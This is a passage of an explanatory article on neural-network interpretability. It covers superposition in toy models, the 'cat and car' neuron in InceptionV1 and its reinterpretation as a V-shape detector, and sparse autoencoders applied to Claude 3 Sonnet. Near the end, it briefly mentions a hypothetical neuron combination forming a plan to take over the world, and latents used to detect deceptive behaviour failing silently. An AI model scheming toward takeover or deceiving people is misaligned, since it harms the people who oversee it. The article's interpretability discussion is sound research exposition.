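|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

As features become rarer, the best arrangement changes in the same order as in the trained networks, from two features to pairs to the pentagon. When each feature appears in 50% of inputs, most inputs contain at least two features, and the pentagon does worst. When each appears in 1%, any given pair occurs together in only one input in 10,000, so the overlaps seldom cause errors.

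The group also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much room each feature had, they used

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, this gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5, as one would expect when five features share two dimensions. In the trained networks, the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues say that some of this looks "too elegant to be true" and may be peculiar to their model. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, and the Redwood group found that the amount of superposition depended considerably on the activation function.

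### How many features fit

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

A rough calculation shows why. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by more than ε, in either sign, with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so a set of N directions with no overlap above ε exists whenever N is less than e^(dε²/4). Doubling the number of dimensions squares this limit. For ε = 0.1, which allows angles between about 84° and 96°, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192.

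However, small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. If k features are present, each overlap has to be below about ε/k to keep the total interference below ε in the worst case. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly as k². In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that no arrangement of directions can use far fewer dimensions if each feature has to be read accurately with a single dot product in every possible combination of k features. For m features, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k² / log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

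A slower method that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activation vector needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis therefore contains two claims that people often treat as one: that a layer stores features as directions, and that the next layer can read them all with dot products. The first can be true without the second if the layer has too few dimensions.

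The k² requirement applies to the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) showed that about k log m dimensions are enough for dot products to work with high probability on a given input. With 100 features present, this lowers the number of dimensions from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

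The exponential growth also assumes that k stays fixed. If each feature is present in a fixed share of inputs, adding features increases k. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the proportion is larger for rarer features.

### Why computing is harder than storing

A layer of a real network has to compute new features from the ones it receives, whereas the pentagon network only copies its input. Elhage and colleagues tested a simple computation, the absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature. They gave 100 features to a network with 40 neurons, which is enough for only 20 features if none share neurons. Each neuron was used for one feature when features were common but for several when they were rare, and in the rare case the network computed useful approximations for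 more than 20 features.

Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron seems to have a clear meaning if one looks only at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but its weaker activations come from a mix of features. Researchers have reported the same pattern in language models.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a layer needs many more neurons to compute features than to store them. Storing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ neurons, while computing them takes at least about √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most about n² / log n features.

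The proof is based on how much information the weights must contain. Suppose a network must compute a million new features, each present when both features in a particular pair are present, with the pairs drawn from a million input features. Specifying one pair takes about 39 bits, so the weights must hold about 39 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 5 million weights, or a square matrix with about 2,200 rows. Superposition cannot reduce this number, because the network must still store which pairs to detect. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit.

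A single fixed task can need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network that detects every possible pair among m features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. Instead, each neuron in this network receives a random subset of the features and checks whether at least two of them are present. To detect a given pair, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. This takes about m^(2/3) neurons, or 100 for 1,000 features, before logarithmic factors that can be substantial. The method works only if few features are present at once. The result is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit because a network that always detects every pair does not need to store a list of pairs.

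### Two meanings of "distributed"

Superposition resembles the distributed representations of the 1980s. Chris Olah (2023), who also worked on the toy models, argues in an informal note that people use "distributed" for two different things, which he calls composition and superposition.

He takes his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a layer of on/off neurons has to represent 16 coloured shapes, made from four colours and four shapes. A localist code uses 16 neurons. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by turning on "green" and "square". A third code, which is the most extreme form of superposition, uses only four neurons and gives each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern.

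Hinton's use of 63 neurons to represent the sizes, colours and makes of cars is an example of composition. Arbitrary patterns could represent the same 1,500 combinations with only 11 neurons, because 11 binary neurons have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible patterns.

Composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A layer with m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ of those states, so n can be at most m. If only one feature is ever present at a time, the layer can represent 2ᵐ different features, but no combinations of them. In most real cases, features combine only a few at a time, which leaves some states free for further features. Olah points out that people often credit distributed representations with both generalizing well and storing more features than there are neurons. The generalization comes from composition and the extra storage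 from superposition, so a network gets more of one by giving up some of the other.

A person can read the compositional code one neuron at a time. The label "green" is correct for any shape, eight labels cover all 16 objects, and a fifth colour would need only one more label. In the four-neuron code, a single neuron might be on for a green square, a red circle and six other objects with nothing in common, so a person can learn little from its value without knowing the other three.

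Superposition also makes it harder to find features one after another. If the directions are all at right angles, a researcher who has found one can remove it from the activation vectors and look for the next in what remains. In the pentagon, however, removing direction 1 leaves a single dimension in which features 2 and 3 point one way and features 4 and 5 point the other, so the four remaining features are harder to distinguish than before.

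### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles and the layer has a dimension for each feature. Rotating the activation vectors by 45° gives one feature per coordinate. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by whether the feature directions overlap, not by whether individual neurons respond to several features. The definition also requires that a single decoder can recover all the features to a chosen accuracy.

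The survey describes another cause, called incidental polysemanticity. Even in a network with enough neurons for every feature, the random starting weights may favour the same neuron for two features, and training may never separate them.

Researchers sometimes look for the wrong features. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who tests x and y separately will find that every neuron responds to both, but the network has only two features, x + y and x − y, in two dimensions.

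A network might also use a code in which features are not directions. For example, the number 0.37 could represent a 3 for one feature and a 7 for another, and no dot product would separate the two values. Elhage and colleagues accept that such codes are possible but expect them to be rare, because a network needs several layers to read them.

Establishing superposition requires finding more recoverable features than dimensions, so mixed neurons alone are not enough. Counting the features is straightforward in the toy model because the experimenters chose them, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model.

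Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of open language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Because they had no list of the models' features, they treated each token as a feature. A language model has an output vector for every token, often more than 50,000 vectors in at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as the toy model predicts.

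This is evidence of overlapping directions in large models, but it is limited. With so many more tokens than dimensions, the vectors have to overlap unless the model fails to represent most of its vocabulary. Random vectors would show the same 1/m pattern. The result also concerns only the last step of the model, where it chooses a token, so we can't infer from it whether the neurons in earlier layers are in superposition.

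### When the features can be recovered

If a layer stores features in superposition, the choice of decoder can determine whether a researcher finds them. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When each feature is present in 1% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU explains about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear decoder never explains more than half, however rare the features are. Interpretability researchers often use a linear decoder, called a probe, to search for a feature, so a poor score does not necessarily mean that the feature is missing.

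These decoders are given the directions, but in a trained network we have to find them. Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied when this is possible for networks trained to classify in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that the correct label depends on the underlying features through n′ weighted sums. They prove that if the layer has at least n′ dimensions, the best network represents the features linearly, to the extent that the labels depend on them. If the layer has fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In an experiment with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones in layers of two, four and six dimensions, and the two did equally well in layers of eight and ten.

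This challenges the toy model, which allows only a linear encoder. A network with fewer dimensions than features might do better with a code that is not a sum of directions. However, the proof assumes that the features can occur in any combination, so it does not cover strictly sparse features, which are what make superposition worthwhile.

Zhou and Klindt give a condition under which sparse features can be recovered even when they outnumber the dimensions. If at most k features are present at once, no set of 2k or fewer directions may contain one that is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, two different combinations of features could produce the same activation vector. The pentagon meets this condition only for k = 1, because any third direction in a plane is a weighted sum of two others. The case where features 1 and 3 together looked like feature 2 is an example of this failure. In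 the group's experiments, an algorithm that was not given the directions recovered the features with an average correlation of about 0.86 when one feature was present at a time, and did much worse when more were present.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) asked whether the same network could have several equally good lists of features. They proved that essentially only one efficient list exists if activation vectors are exactly sums of a few directions and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any shorter list that still describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

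They remark that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. In practice, researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Sparse autoencoders that differ in size or random starting weights find different features. Peng and colleagues answer that a list too short to hold every feature should still contain the most common ones, and longer lists should keep these and add rarer ones.

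The tests used two models that turn texts into vectors, with lists of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every longer list. Lists learned from different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most. This is more agreement than many researchers expected. However, even a direction that appears in every list may reflect a regularity in the texts that the model never uses.

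## The image neuron that answered to both cats and cars

In a network trained on real photographs, unlike in the toy networks, somebody has to judge what a neuron responds to, and that judgement can be wrong. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. The network sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Researchers call the neuron 4e:55 because it is number 55 in layer 4e. It responds strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made it famous argued that cats' faces and car fronts have a shape in common.

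### How to read an image neuron

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies each neuron's weights at many positions across the image. A neuron can therefore respond to a cat's face anywhere in a photograph.

The simplest way to interpret such a neuron is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. But if those images all show dogs on grass, the neuron might be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Looking only at the top images also misses the neuron's weaker responses, which are far more common.

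Feature visualisation produces an image instead of looking for one. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, starts with random noise, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

Here x is the list of pixel values, a is the activation and η is again the learning rate. This is the method that trained the digit network, except that it follows the gradient uphill and changes the input rather than the weights. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is evidence of what makes the neuron respond. Without restrictions, the procedure tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that people cannot recognise. Researchers therefore shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still raise the activation after these changes build up. The final image depends partly on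 how they set up the procedure.

A researcher can also trace a neuron's weights back to the previous layer. If the neuron takes input from a window of 5 by 5 positions, it has 25 weights for each earlier neuron. These weights form a small picture of where in the window the earlier neuron raises or lowers the later neuron's activation. This helps only if the researcher already understands the earlier neurons.

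### Single neurons and random directions

All three methods assume that neurons are worth studying individually. Christian Szegedy, first author of the InceptionV1 paper, and six colleagues had questioned this in 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the images whose activation vector φ(x) at a given layer had the highest dot product with a vector v. When v has a 1 for one neuron and a 0 for every other, this finds the images that activate that neuron most. They then chose v at random. In AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, one random direction seemed to favour white dogs and another dogs with brown heads. They concluded that single neurons were no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents, though they had judged the images by eye and had not scored them.

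David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced this judgement with a count in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled 63,305 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them by marking the pixels they covered. The concepts were objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, the group marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this region M with the region L that people had marked for a concept:

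IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If the neuron's region covers 100 pixels and the concept's covers 300, an overlap of 16 pixels is enough, since together they cover 384 pixels and 16/384 is about 0.042.

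The group then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. That number should have stayed about the same if single neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A handful of top images can share a theme even if most of a direction's high activations match no concept. Bau and colleagues measured many more of those activations, so their count is better evidence that neurons are special, at least in that layer. But it can miss meaningful neurons, because their list of concepts had no general shapes. A neuron that responded to anything V-shaped could count as a detector only if the region it responded to overlapped with something on the list, such as a cat.

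### The case for a mixed neuron

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that people could understand most neurons in InceptionV1 with enough effort. They based this partly on curve detectors, neurons in layer 3b that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. When the group rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation took over. They tested the neurons on synthetic images, photographs and drawn curves, and traced the weights into and out of them. They also set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, following their explanation, and the replacements behaved much like the originals.

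Olah and colleagues presented neuron 4e:55 as an exception. Feature visualisation for this neuron produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. They explicitly denied that it was responding to "some subtle shared feature". The example then spread into teaching material, including an introduction by AISafety.info, which says the neuron happened to get two unrelated features, "as far as anyone can tell".

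Neurons like this would make it much harder to trace weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

*Zoom In* also offered an explanation, based on a different part of the network. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron, and the one in 4c connects to several neurons there that seemed mainly to detect dogs, which are common in ImageNet because more than a hundred of its categories are dog breeds. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. On their reading, the network saves neurons by storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and later layers can recover it as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

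Suppose, for example, that each of four dog neurons has a value of 1 for its own type of dog, and that a car gives all four a value of 0.5. A later neuron could detect cars by computing

ReLU(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ − 1.5).

A car gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a single dog gives ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0. This reading requires a later neuron that uses the combination to tell cars from dogs. Without one, the network has not stored the car in any useful sense.

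### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew both readings of 4e:55 in October 2026. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the passage in which he describes opening a familiar grid of images and wondering, for the first time, what one thing they might show. He concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

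A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* also lists fox faces and V-shaped flames. Round shapes lower the neuron's value.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, explains why the older synthetic images misled people. The procedure that generated them adds whatever raises the activation fastest, and ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur tend to appear even when the neuron responds mainly to a shape. Cammarata's group changed the settings so that the activations along the way stay close to those that real photographs produce. They also looked at both of the neuron's poles, the images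 that raise its value and those that lower it.

Looking at the negative pole improves on the "cat or car" description, which doesn't explain why round things in particular should lower the neuron's value. It also helps a researcher work out what the weights compute. But InceptionV1 uses ReLU neurons, so every negative value becomes zero before it reaches the next layer. Later layers therefore receive the same zero whether a ball pushes the value far below zero or a blank wall leaves it just below.

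Cammarata also reinterprets the dog neurons. According to 高, his group followed the car signal through the network and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that these neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. The signal then continues to the parts of the network that classify cars and those that classify dogs. Cammarata counts more than a hundred such pose neurons in InceptionV1, each responding to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

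Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* therefore says that nothing reads the combination that was supposed to store the car. This claim is hard to check. A later car neuron might have positive weights from several of the pose neurons whether they carry a car feature or only pose, since facing the camera is also useful evidence for recognising the front of a car. Separating these two explanations would require showing the network dogs and cars in the same pose. If the later neuron can tell them apart from the pose neurons alone, the pose neurons do carry a car feature.

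Cammarata says this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published one with the right shape. If he is right, the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 is gone, though superposition could still occur elsewhere, as it does in the toy networks.

### Recursive generalization

For most odd neurons that no single shape explains, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts training with one meaning and gains related meanings, which may lead to further ones. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

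He traces the idea to a subsection of a 2021 paper on CLIP, a system OpenAI trained on captioned images. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which announced that paper, describes a neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The animal and the character are connected by name, though they look nothing alike.

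This explanation differs from the V shape, which all of the neuron's images should share, because the two ends of a chain need not have anything in common. One example is a neuron whose chain begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Chains are also easier to invent, since a person could connect almost any two objects with enough steps.

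The idea can be tested because it predicts the order in which a neuron's responses appear. Copies of the network saved throughout training should show "diy" before "do it yourself", and each new response should start close to one the neuron already has. Under superposition, a new response could appear with no link to the earlier ones. Cammarata reports that the growth pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, the deep layers again came out messy, and he followed the least readable neurons he could find. He says their responses had expanded too far, but to reasonable, closely related concepts.

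### What happens when neurons are scarce

Cammarata blames much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1's neurons on the network's design, which he thinks made its later layers hard to train well. Researchers had thought that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with newer architecture, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

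He also varied the size over a 300-fold range, and describes the networks as broadly readable at every size. Small ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. In a more extreme test, which 高 describes, he cut the 480 neurons of layer 3b to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable. One "curves and loops" neuron took the place of ten curve detectors with different orientations, and two others responded to various circles.

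These results look quite different from the pentagon, where the toy network overlapped unrelated features because it had too few dimensions. One likely reason is that the five features in the toy data occurred independently, so the network had no broader category to merge them into. Curves at neighbouring angles look alike and are useful for similar things, so a neuron that covers several of them is still informative. A fair test of superposition needs rare, unrelated features that all matter to the task, and too few neurons for each to have its own. ImageNet may contain fewer such features than people had assumed.

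Retraining gives limited evidence because the improved networks differ from the original, so their readable neurons do not show what 4e:55 does there. "Easy to interpret" is also a judgement, made by the same team that hoped to find the networks readable.

There is some evidence on the other side from InceptionV1's early layers, where no one had reported much difficulty interpreting neurons. *Zoom In* described curve detectors that together covered every orientation, but they left gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps. No single neuron had stood out as the detector for those angles, so a researcher who examines only neurons would miss these features, even if every neuron has a sensible label. Cammarata argues that sparse autoencoders can make things worse. According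 to 高, he found that the features they produce respond several times as broadly as the original neurons.

### Whether "V shape" is the right label

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay. According to HeadTopics, it now says that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that they share a V shape. This is weaker than his claim from two weeks earlier. A neuron that detects V shapes should respond to a V made of anything, but one that detects cats and cars through their shape might respond much more to a cat's face than to a folded sheet of paper.

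Most photographs may contain a V somewhere, in a roof, a collar or the corner of a table, so the label could fit by chance. Suppose a label fits 80% of all photographs. The chance that it fits 20 unrelated photographs is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But someone who tries 100 equally loose labels should expect about one to fit all 20. A person probably can't consider 100 labels in five seconds, but also has little time to rule any out.

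The responses to round shapes support the label, because a label that fitted everything would not predict them. People also find the contrast natural. A commenter quoted by thezvi compares the neuron to "kiki" and "bouba", made-up words that most people match to a spiky shape and a rounded one.

The neuron does not respond to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The shell result fits Cammarata's reading, because a snail's shell is round. The dobermann result is harder to explain, because the American Kennel Club's breed standard likens the dog's head to a blunt wedge, which many people would call V-shaped. Perhaps the angle is wrong, or the dark muzzle hides the outline. If so, the label needs to specify the angle or the contrast, and can then be tested on other dogs.

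To test the label properly, a researcher could write it down, give it to people who have never seen the neuron's top images, and ask them to predict its responses to new photographs. The most useful photographs are those on which the possible readings disagree:

| New photograph | "Cats and cars" | "V shapes" | "Cats and cars, through their V shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with its front coming to a point | High | High | High |
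| Cat curled up asleep, seen from behind | High | Low | Low |
| Folded sheet of paper in a V | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Snail's shell | Low | Low | Low |

The pool table and the bullet train already show that "cats and cars" is incomplete, much as the folded paper would. They don't show how well "V shapes" predicts the neuron's activation over a random sample of photographs, including weak responses. The label would also have to explain the furry legs that Olah and colleagues saw, and although two legs can form a V, so can many other things.

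Repeating the exercise with random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would help. If people find equally neat labels for those directions, and the labels predict equally well, then finding a label for 4e:55 means little. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison for neurons in language models, and also scores written descriptions by how well they predict activations.

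Ablation tests what the neuron does rather than what activates it. A researcher would set 4e:55 to zero and record how the scores change for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include bullet trains, pool tables and foxes. If the network uses the neuron as a general V detector, removing it should lower the scores for these three categories too in photographs where the shape is visible. If only the cat and car scores fall, the neuron may respond to pool tables without the network using that response. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neuron ablation to test interpretations of a language model.

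The tests could well give different results. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers' criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning include having a short description, reliably detecting a concept and playing one causal role, and that a unit can meet one criterion and fail another. "V shape" is a short description, but the dobermann makes it less clear whether 4e:55 reliably detects V shapes, and whether the unit plays one causal role depends on the result of the ablation.

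IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the whole essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). For 4e:55, the fairest conclusion is that *Zoom In* ruled out a shared feature too soon. The V shape is a good hypothesis for that feature, and a fairly simple experiment could test whether it predicts the neuron's activity better than "cats and cars" does.

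Nanda also objects that even an exactly right label for a neuron may not show what it does in combination with others. In an example that Hindustan Times relays, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. InceptionV1's neurons also work in combination. Layer 4e has 832 of them, which makes 345,696 pairs and more than 95 million groups of three. A correct label for each neuron would greatly narrow down what a combination might mean, but someone would still have to find the combinations that matter.

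## The feature dictionary extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet

If a network stores its features in superposition, most of them lie along directions that don't line up with any single neuron, so labelling neurons one at a time will miss them. By 2023, several groups were using sparse autoencoders to search for these directions. The best-known result came in May 2024, when Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model the company had released that March. This produced millions of directions, many of which seemed to have clear meanings. Researchers have since asked how many of these directions are features of the model and how many are artifacts of the method.

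### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each of its units:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each unit. It multiplies each direction by the unit's number and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

The autoencoder has many more units than x has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues call these units features, but many researchers prefer "latents" because a unit may not match any property that the model itself represents and uses. The dictionary is the full list of directions.

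Training lowers the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared distance measures how badly the sum reproduces the original vector. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero for any one input. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, without becoming any sparser.

Suppose x = (3, 4), c = 0 and λ = 0.1, and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases of 0, 0 and −0.05. Multiplying x by these weights and adding the biases gives −1, −2 and 4.95. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the third direction is active, and the reconstruction is 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96). The squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, so the loss is about 0.50.

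The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could have reproduced the vector exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would then have been 0.7. The loss is lower when one specific latent replaces two general ones, which causes much of the trouble with large dictionaries. The penalty also shrinks the activation from 5 to 4.95. Some newer designs drop the penalty to avoid this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

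### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues took activation vectors from the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They trained three autoencoders, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and their sum explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors.

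One latent in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the group held this latent at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

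Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. When the group raised the latent's value on code with no errors, the model produced an error message.

The group counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working latents out of nearly 34 million.

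Many familiar things also had no latent. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the group found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. The chance passed 50% when the concept appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of working latents, roughly 12 million in the largest dictionary. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

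Sonnet can represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can specify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. The autoencoders were trained on a mixture of text much like Sonnet's training data, so the group could not tell whether a rare borough lacked a latent because it seldom appeared in Sonnet's training data or because it seldom appeared in the autoencoder's.

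### What a label covers

A person or another model guesses a label for each latent from its strongest examples, as with image neurons, because the autoencoder doesn't provide one. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with examples from its top 20 texts. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000 is active 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, so 20 examples make up 0.2% of its activations.

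To check the labels of four latents on weaker activations, the group had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations of each latent. Scores ran from 0, for text unrelated to the label, to 3, for text that the label describes exactly. The labels fitted the strong activations very well and the weak ones less well. The Golden Gate latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. A latent labelled "transit infrastructure", which responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, responded weakly to instructions about which holes to put machine parts through.

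There are three possible explanations. The strength of an activation might reflect how central an example is to the concept, in which case the label is right. Other features might be interfering, as they do in the pentagon. Or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that the strongest examples don't reveal, just as a row of cats and cars didn't reveal the V shape. The group points out that strong activations affect the model most, so errors at the weak end may not matter much. But the group had picked these four latents because they were easy to label.

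They also had trouble answering the converse question, whether a latent is active every time its concept appears. A label can fit every activation of a latent and still be misleading if the latent stays at zero in half the cases where it should be active.

### Splitting and absorption

This question is easier to study with a property that a computer can check, such as the first letter of a word, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used in *A is for Absorption*. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter on words labeled with their first letters.

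One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter correctly. Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the probe's direction for S, but it was active strongly enough to add about as much of the S direction as the S latent normally did. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply lowered the model's score for the letter S. Doing so had little effect when the group first removed the S component from the latent's direction, so the "short" latent had absorbed part of the S latent's function.

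The cause is the same as in the worked example. "Short" always starts with S, so the loss is lower if one latent covers both facts. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using an autoencoder with four latents and artificial data containing four features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. The autoencoder found the wrong directions even though the features were sparse and linear and it had the right number of latents.

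Absorption differs from splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad one. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. A latent for words starting with L can also split into one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. Splitting does little harm, since anyone who finds all the parts can combine them. After absorption, the S latent still looks like an S detector, and only someone who tests it on a word it misses will notice the problem.

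Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A larger dictionary might include latents for the missing London boroughs, but its latents for general properties would probably also miss more cases. This matters most to someone who wants to use a latent to detect something like deceptive behaviour, because the latent might fail to activate in particular cases for no visible reason.

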